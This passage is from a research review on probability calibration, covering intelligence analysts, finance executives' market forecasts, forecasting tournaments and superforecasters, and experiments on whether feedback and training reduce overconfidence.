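It is unclear why the Canadian analysts were right so often. They may have known more, taken more time or benefited from their colleagues' comments. They also wrote their own forecasts. An analyst who has to report on a country can still choose which claims to make and can write "might" when unsure, whereas Friedman's officials had to answer whatever he asked. Mandel and Barnes looked for signs that easy topics explained the good results and found none. In their follow-up, the prominent "key judgments" in reports were as accurate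 as the rest, and near-certain forecasts discriminated less well than others. But analysts had chosen to make all of these forecasts, so the comparison doesn't show how they would have done on questions set by someone else.

Mandel and Barnes prefer to explain the underconfidence by accountability. Analysts must defend their forecasts to managers and skeptical readers, and a confident mistake can hurt them. This explanation fits the Canadian results, in which analysts were typically underconfident by 11 points on harder forecasts and by four on easier ones, the opposite of what the hard-easy effect predicts. They were also somewhat more underconfident about important forecasts. In Policy Options, a Canadian policy magazine, the researchers called the finding "somewhat surprising" and attributed it to the pressure on analysts to be right about the hardest and most important questions.

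Accountability is plausibly part of the explanation too, but the evidence for it is indirect. Difficulty and importance together accounted for only about an eighth of the variation in underconfidence. Even the "harder" forecasts had a discrimination of 0.913, so they were hard only by the standards of a very successful group. Fear of blame also doesn't always make people cautious. An agency that expects blame for missing a foreign bomb program has a reason to predict too many such programs, much as a doctor may overstate the chance of pneumonia.

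None of these studies separates the effect of accountability from that of question choice. The Canadian reports and Friedman's surveys differ in both, and also in time and expertise. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to give analysts the same questions twice, once as a private quiz and once as forecasts they would have to defend.

Until someone runs that experiment, it would be risky to correct one group's probabilities using another group's record. Mandel and Barnes found that a formula that made every forecast more extreme, turning 75% into about 92%, could reduce the Canadian analysts' typical error from about 13 points to four. Friedman advises officials to do the reverse and treat a claim that seems likely as closer to 60% than to 90%. Each correction suits the group it was developed for, and Mandel and Barnes warn other agencies to study their own forecasts before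 using the formula.

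## Company executives and tournament forecasters

Many intelligence forecasts are hard to score because they are vaguely worded and people can argue about what happened. Stock market forecasts have neither problem. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has a published value every trading day, and finance executives follow it because investors compare the executives' companies with it. Nobody routinely scores these executives' forecasts, so they can be used to test whether seeing clear outcomes is enough to make people well calibrated. Volunteers in forecasting tournaments get both outcomes and scores.

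### Ranges for the stock market

Every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011, Duke University asked American finance executives, most of them chief financial officers, to forecast the S&P 500's return over the next year. Each executive gave an expected return, a low figure that they thought the return had a 10% chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a 10% chance of exceeding. If the executives were well calibrated, the actual return would fall between the low and high figures 80% of the time. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) analyzed 13,346 of these forecasts and found that it did so only 36% of the time.

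| | Executives' average answer | Actual one-year returns, 1950–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Low figure | −2.7% | −13.4% |
| Expected or average return | 5.8% | 8.4% |
| High figure | 11.8% | 28.8% |
| Width of range | 14.5 points | 42.2 points |

The executives thought the market varies much less than it does, and only about 3% of them gave a range as wide as the historical one. Excessive optimism alone doesn't explain their errors, because the return fell below their range 31% of the time and above it 33% of the time.

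These forecasts provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests. Everyone who answered in the same quarter was forecasting the same return, and the 40 surveys cover only about ten separate years, including the crash of 2008. Even in the calm period from June 2003 to November 2006, the ranges contained the return only 59% of the time. Ben-David and colleagues put the standard error of their overall figure at about eight percentage points after allowing for overlapping forecast periods, so bad luck is unlikely to explain a shortfall of more than 40 points.

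Weak arithmetic doesn't explain the executives' narrow ranges either. In one survey, researchers asked how many years it would take to turn $1 into $1 million by doubling it every year. About half the executives came within a year of the right answer, 20, and the size of their error on this question had no significant relation to how narrow their ranges were.

The executives did better on ten-year returns than on one-year returns, and feedback can't have produced the better result because the study ended before any ten-year outcome was known. From 2002, they gave ranges for the average annual return over the next ten years. Those ranges were about three-quarters as wide as the historical record implied, while their one-year ranges were about a third as wide. The historical figure for ten-year returns is rough, because 1950 to 2011 contains only six separate decades.

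### What one miss changed

*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) extended the data to 2017. In the newer surveys, the ranges contained the return only 24% of the time. The researchers also followed individual executives and found 4,643 cases in which one gave a range, saw the year's return and then gave a range for the next year.

Among executives whose ranges missed the actual return, the average range was 12.3 percentage points wide. An executive with a range of that width who expected a return of 5% might have given a range from about −1% to 11%, and would have missed if the market returned 20%. After a miss, the next range was 2.0 points wider on average, so an executive who still expected 5% would give a range from about −2% to 12%. If returns vary as much as they did between 2000 and 2018, this widening raises the chance that the range will contain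 the next return from roughly 28% to 32%. Reaching 80% would require a range about 44 points wide.

The executives had apparently noticed their misses. For example, those surprised by a low return mainly extended the lower part of their range. But they widened their ranges by only 2.0 points after a miss and narrowed them by 5.6 points on average after a success, which undid much of what they learned from failure. Someone whose ranges contain the outcome 80% of the time has four successes for every miss, so to stay at that level they must widen their ranges four times as much after a miss as they narrow them after a success. The executives' changes cancel out when the range contains the outcome about 26% of the time, or 37% using the figures without statistical controls. The actual rate over the whole period was 31.5%.

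That calculation treats averages as if they were a fixed rule, and some of the changes are probably noise. A person who happens to give an unusually narrow range is more likely to miss, and will probably give a more typical range next time even if they have learned nothing. After Boutros and colleagues adjusted for this, executives who had missed gave ranges only 1.2 points wider than executives who had not.

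More experience didn't solve the problem. Executives who missed widened their ranges by about three points the first time they could respond to an outcome, but by the ninth time the effect had disappeared. Those who started with the narrowest ranges, and so had the most to learn, widened them by only 0.3 points. The most persistent participant, who made 44 forecasts, started with a range five points wide. The running average of this person's range widths rose to about 13 points over the next 17 forecasts and then stayed there.

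Boutros and colleagues explain the slow learning with a model in which people combine each new return with a firmly held belief about how much the market varies. A simplified version of their formula is:

new variance = (n × old variance + squared surprise) / (n + 1)

Here the person acts as if their belief rests on n past years, and the surprise is the gap between the actual return and the one they expected. For the executive above, the surprise was 15 points, and widening the range from 12.3 to 14.3 points implies an n of about 26. Someone might respond this way after watching 26 very calm years.

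No such run of years had occurred. Ben-David and colleagues found that 58% of the executives' forecasts implied less variation than the market had shown in its calmest year since 1950. The formula can explain why the executives moved slowly, but not why they started so far from the truth when anyone could look up past returns.

These results are strong evidence that clear outcomes alone are not enough for good calibration. They are weaker evidence about quick and frequent outcomes, because a weather forecaster sees more separate outcomes in a week than the executives saw in a decade. NBER's *Are There Predictable Errors in Investor Expectations?* (2026) reports that people surveyed about company earnings and market returns during the global financial crisis also showed little sign of learning from earlier errors.

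### Paying businesses to forecast their sales

Perhaps the executives would have learned more if they had been rewarded for accuracy. In *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025) paid business owners for accurate forecasts. They surveyed 6,594 American businesses, most of them small, in up to ten rounds between 2019 and 2024. The owners forecast how much revenue they would receive through a particular payments company over the next three months, and the researchers checked the forecasts against the company's records. An owner whose forecast was within 10% of the true figure normally won $25.

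Only 18% of the forecasts won. The owners also named a lowest and a highest outcome, and 39% of actual revenues fell outside that range. The researchers paid each round's winners before the next round began, so owners had simple feedback as well as their own sales figures. Yet an owner's errors resembled those they had made more than two years earlier.

Bloom and colleagues then ran four randomized trials:

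- Raising the prize, to as much as $400, increased the share of winning forecasts by 0.9 percentage points for each extra $100.
- Showing owners their recent sales before they made a forecast increased it by about two points.
- Practice at forecasting for an imaginary business had no measurable effect.
- Asking owners to think through different scenarios first also had no measurable effect.

None of the gains lasted into later rounds. However, the prize depended only on an owner's single best guess, with no penalty for giving too narrow a range, so the trials don't show what effect scoring the owners' probabilities would have. Owners also have a stake in their own success, as the clinical trial investigators did, and the owners' forecasts were 16% too high on average.

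### Political experts who were not scored

Political experts can dispute a failed forecast more easily than finance executives can. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts over many years and published the results in 2005. He found that experts often explained away their failed predictions, for instance by saying that the event had almost happened or that only their timing was wrong. Experts who reason this way can remain just as confident even after seeing every outcome.

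Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, report that Tetlock's experts were overconfident by 12 percentage points on average. The figure was above 20 points for long-term forecasts in an expert's own field, but only about three for short-term forecasts outside it. Because these forecasts differed in both field and time horizon, we can't tell from the comparison which one caused the greater overconfidence. But people forecasting outside their field were no less accurate than the specialists, which suggests that the specialists' extra knowledge was less useful than they believed.

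Moore and colleagues point out that these experts had no reward for accuracy, no training in probability, little practice, and no feedback that was both prompt and clear. Tetlock's next project provided most of what they had lacked.

### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency that serves the US intelligence community, began a forecasting tournament among five research groups. Tetlock helped lead one, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations, blogs and word of mouth. The project was so much more accurate than the other groups that IARPA stopped funding them after two years.

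IARPA wrote questions with a deadline and a precise test, such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by September 30, 2011. It tried to leave out events with less than a 10% or more than a 90% chance of happening. Forecasters divided 100% among the possible outcomes, much as Friedman recommends to analysts, and could change their answer any day until the question closed. The project then calculated a Brier score for each day's forecast. Forecasters could see their average score on a leaderboard, which changed whenever a question closed. They received a modest payment for taking part, but nothing extra for accuracy.

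Moore and colleagues examined 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 volunteers made on 344 questions over three years. On average, the volunteers gave the outcome they thought most likely a probability of 65.4%, and they were right 63.3% of the time. Security officials in Friedman's surveys were overconfident by almost 20 points on the same kind of measure. The volunteers made their worst errors when they claimed certainty, which they did in about 8% of their forecasts. Those forecasts were right only 84% of the time, less often than forecasts made with 95% confidence, and they were especially inaccurate soon after a question opened.

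The project randomly assigned people to work alone or in an online team of about 15, with or without training.

| | Average confidence | Share right | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

The training took about an hour. It advised people to start with how often similar events had happened, to average several opinions, and to use statistical models where they could. It also warned them about overconfidence and excessive caution. At the end, they took a short test, stated how sure they were of their answers, and learned how accurate they had been.

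This one hour of training halved overconfidence for the rest of the forecasting year among people working alone, mostly by making them less confident. Team members shared evidence and criticized one another's reasoning, and they were right more often, but teams without training were not clearly better calibrated than untrained individuals. Moore and colleagues suspect that teams worked as well as they did because the members were strangers whose only shared task was to be accurate, so they had little reason to suppress disagreement.

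### Did the scores teach anyone?

Moore and colleagues found that forecasters in their second or third year of the tournament were no better calibrated than those in their first, although the tournament's good results are often taken as evidence for feedback. Even in the first month, average confidence was only two points above accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that calibration should have improved with experience if feedback was essential.

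Scoring might still have helped without teaching forecasters anything. People who expect a score may check the news more carefully or hesitate before typing 100%, even on the first day. The tournament can't test this because everyone in it received scores. A test would need a group that made the same forecasts but never saw a leaderboard.

The finance executives can't serve as that missing group either. They gave ranges, which tend to produce more overconfidence, as they did among the Canadian analysts. The tournament forecasters could also revise their answers as a deadline approached and the result became clearer. They were well-educated volunteers, many of whom spent hours each week on the task. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap. Moore and colleagues note that even the untrained people working alone were less than half as overconfident as the average in earlier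 research, and say that their data do little to explain why.

### Superforecasters

The project also put its most accurate participants, called superforecasters, in a separate group. Moore and colleagues left them out of the figures for the second and third years, so the good calibration in the table didn't depend on them. But leaving them out also removed some of the best forecasters from the more experienced groups, which could have hidden a real improvement with experience.

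Choosing people by score can produce a well-calibrated group even if nobody learns. Suppose 1,000 people make forecasts for a year, and some always exaggerate, some are always too cautious, and some are about right. An organizer who keeps the 20 people with the best Brier scores will have a group that is much better calibrated than the original thousand. Some of the 20 will also have been lucky, and their scores will probably get worse the next year. A superforecaster's record is thus a reason to trust that person on similar questions, but it doesn't show that being scored made them good. The same would be true of "superjudges" chosen by score to judge AI debates.

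Forecasting unfamiliar subjects is a more demanding test for superforecasters. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts between June and October 2022 to forecast threats to humanity and related developments in technology. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, on subjects including AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons and renewable energy.

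The Institute reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) that superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat the simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends.

Both groups also badly underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so than the experts. Across three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the superforecasters gave the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by 2025. In July 2026, the Institute reported that AI models had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, a continuing test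 of forecasting accuracy, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum post that examines the claim critically.

The superforecasters seem to have generally expected less change than the experts. This helped them when forecasting how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. Their median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, while the true figure was 0.01 million. Expecting little change works well on many questions but badly in a field that is moving unusually fast.

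Four AI results don't show that superforecasters are poorly calibrated in general, because one mistaken belief about the speed of AI progress would have spoiled all four forecasts. But their records on world politics didn't prevent that mistake. Taking the median forecast greatly improved accuracy across the tournament, but it couldn't remove an error that most of the superforecasters shared.

The Institute had also hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose views on distant risks to trust, but participants' scores on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with the probabilities they gave for catastrophes by 2100. Those scores may be too noisy to rank individuals reliably, so a correlation could still emerge when more questions can be scored in 2030.

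## Experiments that supply feedback

In an experiment, the researcher decides who gets feedback, what kind and how much. This separates the effect of feedback from other differences between groups, which comparing existing groups, such as tournament forecasters and finance executives, can't do. Researchers have mostly found that feedback on calibration quickly reduces overconfidence. It is less clear what people learn from this feedback, and what they learn affects whether the improvement carries over to another subject.

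### Shifting the numbers or understanding the cases

A person who sees that they are overconfident could lower their stated probabilities by a rule, such as saying 75% when they feel 90% sure, or they could learn more about the cases and make fewer mistakes. In Keren's account of bridge, the rule would improve only how the player translates a feeling into a number, while learning about the cases would improve the player's mental model.

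Suppose someone judges 80 claims, half of them true. They give 40 claims a 90% chance of being true, and 30 of those are true. They give the other 40 a 10% chance, and 10 of those are true. The table shows how each kind of learning would change the parts of their Brier score in this invented example.

| | Stated probabilities | Shares true | Calibration term | Resolution term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
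| Before training | 90% and 10% | 75% and 25% | 0.0225 | 0.0625 | 0.2100 |
| After learning the rule | 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| After learning about the cases | 90% and 10% | 85% and 15% | 0.0025 | 0.1225 | 0.1300 |
| Using the rule on an easier subject | 75% and 25% | 90% and 10% | 0.0225 | 0.1600 | 0.1125 |

The rule makes calibration perfect but leaves resolution unchanged, because the same claims stay in the same two groups. Learning about the cases moves claims between the groups. The person spots four false claims they would have rated at 90% and swaps them with four true claims they would have rated at 10%. Their calibration also improves, although they still say 90% and 10%. So better calibration alone doesn't show which kind of learning took place.

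Changing the difficulty can reveal it. In the last row, the person moves to an easier subject, where 90% of the claims that feel 90% likely are true. The rule now makes them underconfident by 15 percentage points, and their calibration is as bad as it was before training. Without the rule, they would have scored 0.09.

### Eleven sessions, mostly one lesson

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff ran the best-known training experiments, reported in *Training for calibration* (1980). In the first, people answered 200 general-knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions, choosing between two answers and stating how sure they were. After each session, they received a calibration graph and several scores, then discussed them with an experimenter for five to ten minutes. The researchers never told them which answers were right, so they received detailed feedback on their confidence without any information about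 the subjects of the questions.

Participants' calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern. The two experiments trained 24 people in all. Stone and Opel (2000) report in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* that the feedback had no effect on resolution.

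Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) thought the speed of the improvement suggested that people had learned "simple adjustments" to the numbers they gave. This seems right, because someone can start using a rule as soon as they see their graph, whereas learning about a subject usually takes longer, and these people had no answers to learn from. But Koriat and colleagues cautioned that overconfidence might begin in how people weigh evidence, even if changing the numbers can hide it.

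### Outcomes, graphs and scores

Benson and Onkal compared four kinds of feedback in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*. People forecast 55 college football games in each of four weekly sessions and received feedback before each of the last three. Some learned only the results. Others received information about their calibration, their resolution, or other statistics based on the Brier score.

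Only calibration feedback clearly helped. Calibration improved in a single step between the second and third sessions, so people seem to have needed two rounds of feedback. Resolution feedback, which told people how well they separated winners from losers, didn't make them better at it. People who received any of the three statistical summaries began to use rounder numbers, and those who received calibration or resolution feedback also used fewer different numbers. We would expect these changes in how people use the scale if they were learning rules.

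Every group in the experiment received feedback, as Niu and Harvey point out. People who learned only the results became less overconfident over the four weeks, but they might have done so without feedback. Their calibration term got worse.

Onkal and Muradoglu reported better results for outcome feedback. They randomly assigned 68 business students in Turkey to three groups. Each week for four weeks, the students forecast the price change of each of 34 stocks by dividing 100% probability among six ranges. The first group received the latest prices. The second also saw each result next to their own forecast, and the third received all of this plus a Brier score and a summary of their calibration. The median calibration term improved in all three groups between the first week and the last.

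But the market also changed. A forecaster who gave all six ranges the same probability every week would have improved from 0.079 to 0.057 without learning anything. The group that received only prices improved only slightly more, from 0.061 to 0.035. The other two groups improved about twice as much as that group, but they started from worse scores and finished only slightly ahead of it. The students who received scores and calibration summaries were the only group whose median Brier score in the final week was better than the equal-probability forecaster's. They became slightly better at distinguishing the price changes that would occur, so performance feedback may sometimes improve resolution a little when people also see the outcomes.

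Outcome feedback seems to help more when the questions resemble one another. In a 1993 experiment that Niu and Harvey review, Winman and Juslin asked people which of two causes of death was more common in Sweden. People who learned after each answer whether they were right were no longer overconfident by the fourth block of questions, while a group without feedback still was. Keren found no such benefit for unrelated general-knowledge questions, which fits his view that people learn from related items. Feedback on similar questions doesn't always correct overconfidence, however. When Subbotin asked people to compare the sizes of European cities or countries, feedback reduced underconfidence on easy comparisons but not overconfidence on hard ones.

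### A calibration graph or an art lecture

Stone and Opel tested the two kinds of learning. They showed 100 slides of artworks, half hard to date and half easy, to 84 students who knew little about art history. The students stated the probability that each work came from the later of two periods. The researchers then randomly divided the students into three groups.

One group of 29 received graphs of their own calibration and two to five minutes of individual advice, which stressed avoiding extreme probabilities where appropriate. A second group of 30 heard a half-hour lecture on the features of each period and practiced on 20 slides. The remaining 25 did an unrelated task. All three groups then judged 100 new slides.

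| | Calibration graph | Art lecture | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence, hard slides (points) | 18.8 → 10.6 | 17.6 → 18.4 | 18.8 → 16.8 |
| Overconfidence, easy slides (points) | 4.2 → −2.2 | 4.1 → 11.2 | 4.9 → 2.3 |
| Resolution term, hard slides | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
| Share right, hard slides | 56% → 58% | 57% → 71% | 58% → 60% |
| Brier score, hard slides | 0.293 → 0.259 | 0.287 → 0.233 | 0.286 → 0.273 |

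The students with graphs became less overconfident, mainly because they rarely answered 0% or 100% any more. Most of their answers were now between 30% and 70%. Their resolution didn't improve, and they became slightly underconfident on the easy slides. It looks very much as if they had adopted a rule of avoiding extreme answers. Their advantage over the untrained students was barely statistically significant on the hard slides and not significant on the easy ones.

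The lecture taught students a lot about art without teaching them the limits of what they had learned. On easy slides, their confidence rose more than their accuracy. Stone and Opel suspect this was because the lecturer presented the features of each period as fairly firm rules, so the students reasonably expected those features to be decisive in more cases than they were.

Yet the students who heard the lecture had the best Brier score on the hard slides, and were the only group to score better than they would have by answering 50% every time. The group with graphs was the best calibrated, so choosing by calibration alone would have favored those students even though they were wrong far more often. Stone and Opel recommend combining the two kinds of training.

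### Time series and oil wells

*The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions* (Bolger and Önkal-Atay, 2004) provides better evidence that feedback can teach people about the cases they judge. Participants gave ranges meant to contain the true values of time series (measurements taken one after another, such as monthly sales) with a stated probability. The series differed in how much they fluctuated at random and in whether they had a trend. After receiving feedback, participants gave ranges for new series and could also change the probabilities.

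Participants were overconfident at first and improved significantly. Bolger and Önkal-Atay conclude that they improved mainly by learning to judge how much random variation each series contained. Making every range extremely wide would also have reduced their overconfidence, but someone who can judge the variation can give a wide range for an erratic series and a narrow one for a steady series. The finance executives never learned to judge the stock market's variation in this way, perhaps because they saw one new return a year instead of many series at once.

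Onkal and Muradoglu cite two field studies from the 1980s in which calibration feedback also helped working weather forecasters. This makes it even harder to attribute the forecasters' good calibration to seeing outcomes alone.

The management researchers Russo and Schoemaker describe a more famous example, a training program for geologists at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. The geologists had been giving a 40% chance of oil to sites where they found it less than 20% of the time. The company gave them files on past sites with the results removed. For each site, they estimated the chance of finding oil and a range for how much a successful well would produce, then learned what had happened. After the training, when they said 30%, they found oil about three times in ten.

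The training was sensible because it let experts practice on dozens of real cases from their own field without waiting for drilling results. But the story is weak evidence that the training caused the change, because Russo and Schoemaker describe no comparison group of untrained geologists. Better surveying methods might explain part of it. Without a measure of resolution, we also can't tell whether the geologists learned to read the files better or just to halve their first guess.

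### How much feedback people need

Correcting a general tendency towards overconfidence takes very little feedback. In a 1987 experiment that Stone and Opel describe, Arkes and colleagues gave people five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who then learned the answers were slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while those who didn't were overconfident. Friedman's security officials improved after two minutes of reading about other people's errors. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice studied 153 business students who made 52 football forecasts over 11 weeks. They found that less than half an hour of training modestly reduced overconfidence.

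Additional feedback often has no further benefit. Niu and Harvey asked people to forecast inflation using real records from unnamed countries. People who were told the true figures were less overconfident than those who received no feedback, but telling them more often had no greater effect. Feedback also reduced their tendency to forecast too much inflation, but it made their forecasts more erratic, which canceled out that benefit.

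The content of the feedback matters more than the amount. Arkes and colleagues' five questions worked because the answers surprised people. In another experiment that Stone and Opel discuss, learning the answers to a vocabulary test made people more overconfident, presumably because they thought they were doing better than they were. Kelly and Mandel cite two exceptions to the usual finding that performance feedback improves calibration, including Doussau and colleagues' study of cancer trial forecasts.

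Stone and Opel's students improved their resolution after half an hour of instruction, but deciding which of two periods an artwork comes from is much simpler than judging an oil field. These results don't mean that a few minutes are enough to understand a subject.

### How long the gain lasts

Most researchers tested people within hours or days of training. Stone and Opel's students had their graphs and notes in front of them. Niu and Harvey found that the reduction in overconfidence outlasted the feedback, which suggests that people had learned something and weren't just trying harder because they expected to see the results. The Good Judgment Project's training helped for the rest of a forecasting year, although its participants continued to receive scores.

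The best evidence on whether the effects of training last comes from Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), *How well do probability experts assess probabilities?*. They retested 15 of the 24 people from their training experiments, three months to a year later, on 500 questions about populations, distances and historical dates, and compared the results with those of 12 untrained people and the eight academic experts described in the first section. In the table, sensitivity is the increase in average confidence from hard to easy questions divided by the increase in accuracy, so 1 is ideal.

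| | Untrained | Trained | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence (points) | +5.7 | −2.9 | −6.8 |
| Calibration term | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| Answers given with 100% confidence | 22% | 10% | 8% |
| Share of those answers that were right | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Sensitivity to difficulty | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The trained people were still significantly better calibrated than either of the other groups and much more careful about claiming certainty. The researchers asked the trained people and the experts, but not the untrained people, to be as well calibrated as possible, which may explain part of the trained people's advantage. Nine of the original 24 were also missing. Still, people could plausibly remember a lesson as simple as "be less sure" for a year.

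### Whether it carries over to another subject

The original training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. In the retest, the trained people were no better at noticing difficulty than people with no training, which may explain the limited carryover. Accuracy across all three groups was about 24 percentage points higher on the easy questions than on the hard ones, but with a sensitivity of 0.30, a person's confidence would rise by only about seven points.

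The trained group's good calibration depended on how hard the test was. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated that the trained group would be best calibrated on a test where they got 63% of the answers right, and the untrained group on one where they got 78% right. The trained group got about 67% right on the retest, the same as in their last round of training. On an easier test, the untrained group might have been better calibrated than the trained group. The researchers acknowledged that the trained group may have been "just lucky" in the test they received.

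Kelly and Mandel provide a sharper test, because their 70 intelligence analysts began with opposite errors on two tasks. The analysts took a three-to-four-hour online course with six sets of general-knowledge questions. After each set, they received the right answers and a summary of their calibration. They also learned techniques such as assuming that an answer was wrong and explaining why. Before and after the course, they answered 20 true-or-false questions and gave 20 ranges, all about city populations, but there was no untrained group for comparison.

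The analysts' ranges, which had been much too narrow, became far better calibrated. But the analysts became even more underconfident about their true-or-false answers. If they had become better at judging how much they knew, both errors should have shrunk. Improvement on one task was also almost unrelated to improvement on the other (correlation −0.06), although both tasks drew on the same knowledge. Practice alone might explain some of the changes, but it's hard to see why it would reduce one error and increase the other.

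Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly made people less confident. Its content encouraged lower confidence, since it taught analysts to start with extremely wide ranges and covered overconfidence much more than underconfidence. If the researchers had tested only ranges, the course would have looked like a clear success.

The improvement in ranges did carry over from the course's varied questions to city populations, so training can transfer to a new subject as long as people make the same kind of error there. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy, warned in 2025 that training may overcorrect people unless it suits the task and their initial bias. It also cites a review of 56 studies in which teaching people learning strategies, such as predicting their results and then checking them, moderately improved calibration. Kadane and Lichtenstein, however, suggested that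 efforts to train people to be calibrated might be misplaced.

When a subject's difficulty is unknown, sensitivity to difficulty would be more useful than a rule, and the retest shows that this sensitivity can vary. The eight experts were much more sensitive to difficulty than the other groups, which is more favorable to them than Perceptronics' description of their flat calibration curves. Reading the research may have helped them, or they may have been unusual to begin with. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff were two of the eight, and both were more sensitive than the experts' average. They suggested that a person might first judge how sure they felt and then lower that figure if the question seemed hard, but said they hadn't consciously done this and didn't know how they had done so well.

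## Which features of a domain go with good calibration

The training experiments show that feedback can reduce overconfidence, but not that it explains why some professions are well calibrated and others aren't. Many researchers believe it does. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) write in *How generalizable is good judgment?* that experts predict better when they get regular, clear feedback and repeated opportunities to learn. Their examples are meteorologists, professional bridge players and racetrack bookmakers, whom they describe as well calibrated in their own fields.

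These examples are all successes, so they don't show whether other people get the same feedback and do badly. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, but when Wagenaar and Keren tested them on how often certain types of hand occur, they were no better calibrated than lay people (described in Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009, *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*). Wagenaar and Keren explained that dealers have little motivation to pay attention to the outcomes. A dealer has to follow the house rules whatever the odds are.

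### The groups side by side

The two tables below compare eight groups from the earlier sections, starting with the feedback they get. The entries are necessarily rough.

| Group | Calibration | Similar cases | Wait for outcome | Clear outcome | Outcomes seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain forecasters | Good | Yes | A day or two | Yes | All |
| Expert bridge players | Good | Yes | Minutes | Yes | All |
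| Amateur bridge players | Overconfident | Yes | Minutes | Yes | All |
| Cancer specialists (survival) | Good | Yes | About a year | Yes | Probably most |
| Outpatient doctors (pneumonia) | Estimates far too high | Yes | Days, or never | Often not | A skewed selection |
| Canadian intelligence analysts | Underconfident | Some | Varies | Usually | Many, from the news |
| Finance executives | Ranges far too narrow | Yes | A year | Yes | All |
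| Tournament volunteers | Good | Few | Until the question closes | Yes | All |

The second table covers everything else. When people give ranges, the question sets how often the outcome should fall inside them, so there is no natural base rate.

| Group | Practice in stating numbers | Scored | Both errors equally costly | Statistical aids | Base rate | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain forecasters | Daily | Yes | Yes, under their score | Computer guidance | About 20% | Moderate |
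| Expert bridge players | None | No | Roughly | Known odds | Not reported | Moderate |
| Amateur bridge players | None | No | Roughly | Few | About 60% | Moderate |
| Cancer specialists | Unclear | No | Unclear | Survival statistics | Fixed by question | High |
| Outpatient doctors | Little | No | No, missing a case is worse | Published rates, little used | Low | High |
| Canadian analysts | Regular | No | No, a confident mistake is worse | None reported | Near even | Low |
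| Finance executives | Up to four times a year | No | Unclear | Past returns, little used | Fixed by question | Very high |
| Tournament volunteers | Frequent | Yes | Yes, under their score | Base rates and models | Mostly 10–90% | High |

The four groups with good calibration all predict events with clear outcomes, and all of them have some source of statistics about similar cases. But every feature in the tables has at least one awkward exception:

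- **Similar cases.** The finance executives forecast the same index every time and stayed overconfident. The volunteers answered questions about all sorts of political events and were nearly calibrated.
- **Speed.** Amateur bridge players learn the result within minutes, and cancer specialists wait about a year.
- **Clarity.** Nobody can dispute the closing value of the S&P 500, but this didn't help the executives.
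- **Share of outcomes seen.** Poker players who fold often never learn whether they would have won, yet their estimates were close to the true odds.
- **Practice in stating numbers.** Keren's bridge experts had none.
- **Scoring.** Nobody scored the bridge experts' or the cancer specialists' probabilities. Both of the groups that do get scores are well calibrated, but the volunteers already were in their first month.
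- **Equal costs.** Amateur bridge players face much the same costs as experts.
- **Statistical aids.** The forecasters at Great Falls scored as well before they saw the computer's guidance as they did afterward.
- **Base rate.** Rain fell in about 22% of the periods that Bickel and colleagues checked, and 8% of the patients with sore throats had a streptococcal infection. The Weather Service's errors were modest, while the physicians' estimates were far too high.
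- **Difficulty.** The volunteers and Friedman's security officials were right about equally often, but the officials were far more overconfident.

A feature with exceptions can still matter, because it may work only in combination with others. But with ten features and only eight groups, many combinations would fit the tables perfectly. We need a theory that predicts which features should matter and explains why.

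### Theories of expertise

Shanteau (1992) argued in *Competence in experts* that researchers had paid too little attention to the tasks experts perform. Psychologists who studied decisions had mostly looked at fields concerned with human behavior, such as clinical psychology, and thought poorly of experts, while those who studied thinking had looked at more static subjects, such as physics, and were impressed. Shanteau thought experts do better when they judge things rather than human behavior, when what they judge is stable, when problems repeat and can be broken into parts, and when they have feedback and decision aids.

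His review found expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, chess masters and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Physicians appeared on both lists. The studies in this report don't fit the scheme well. Weather changes constantly, yet weather forecasters are well calibrated, and the Canadian intelligence analysts put 94% of their forecasts on the right side of 50%.

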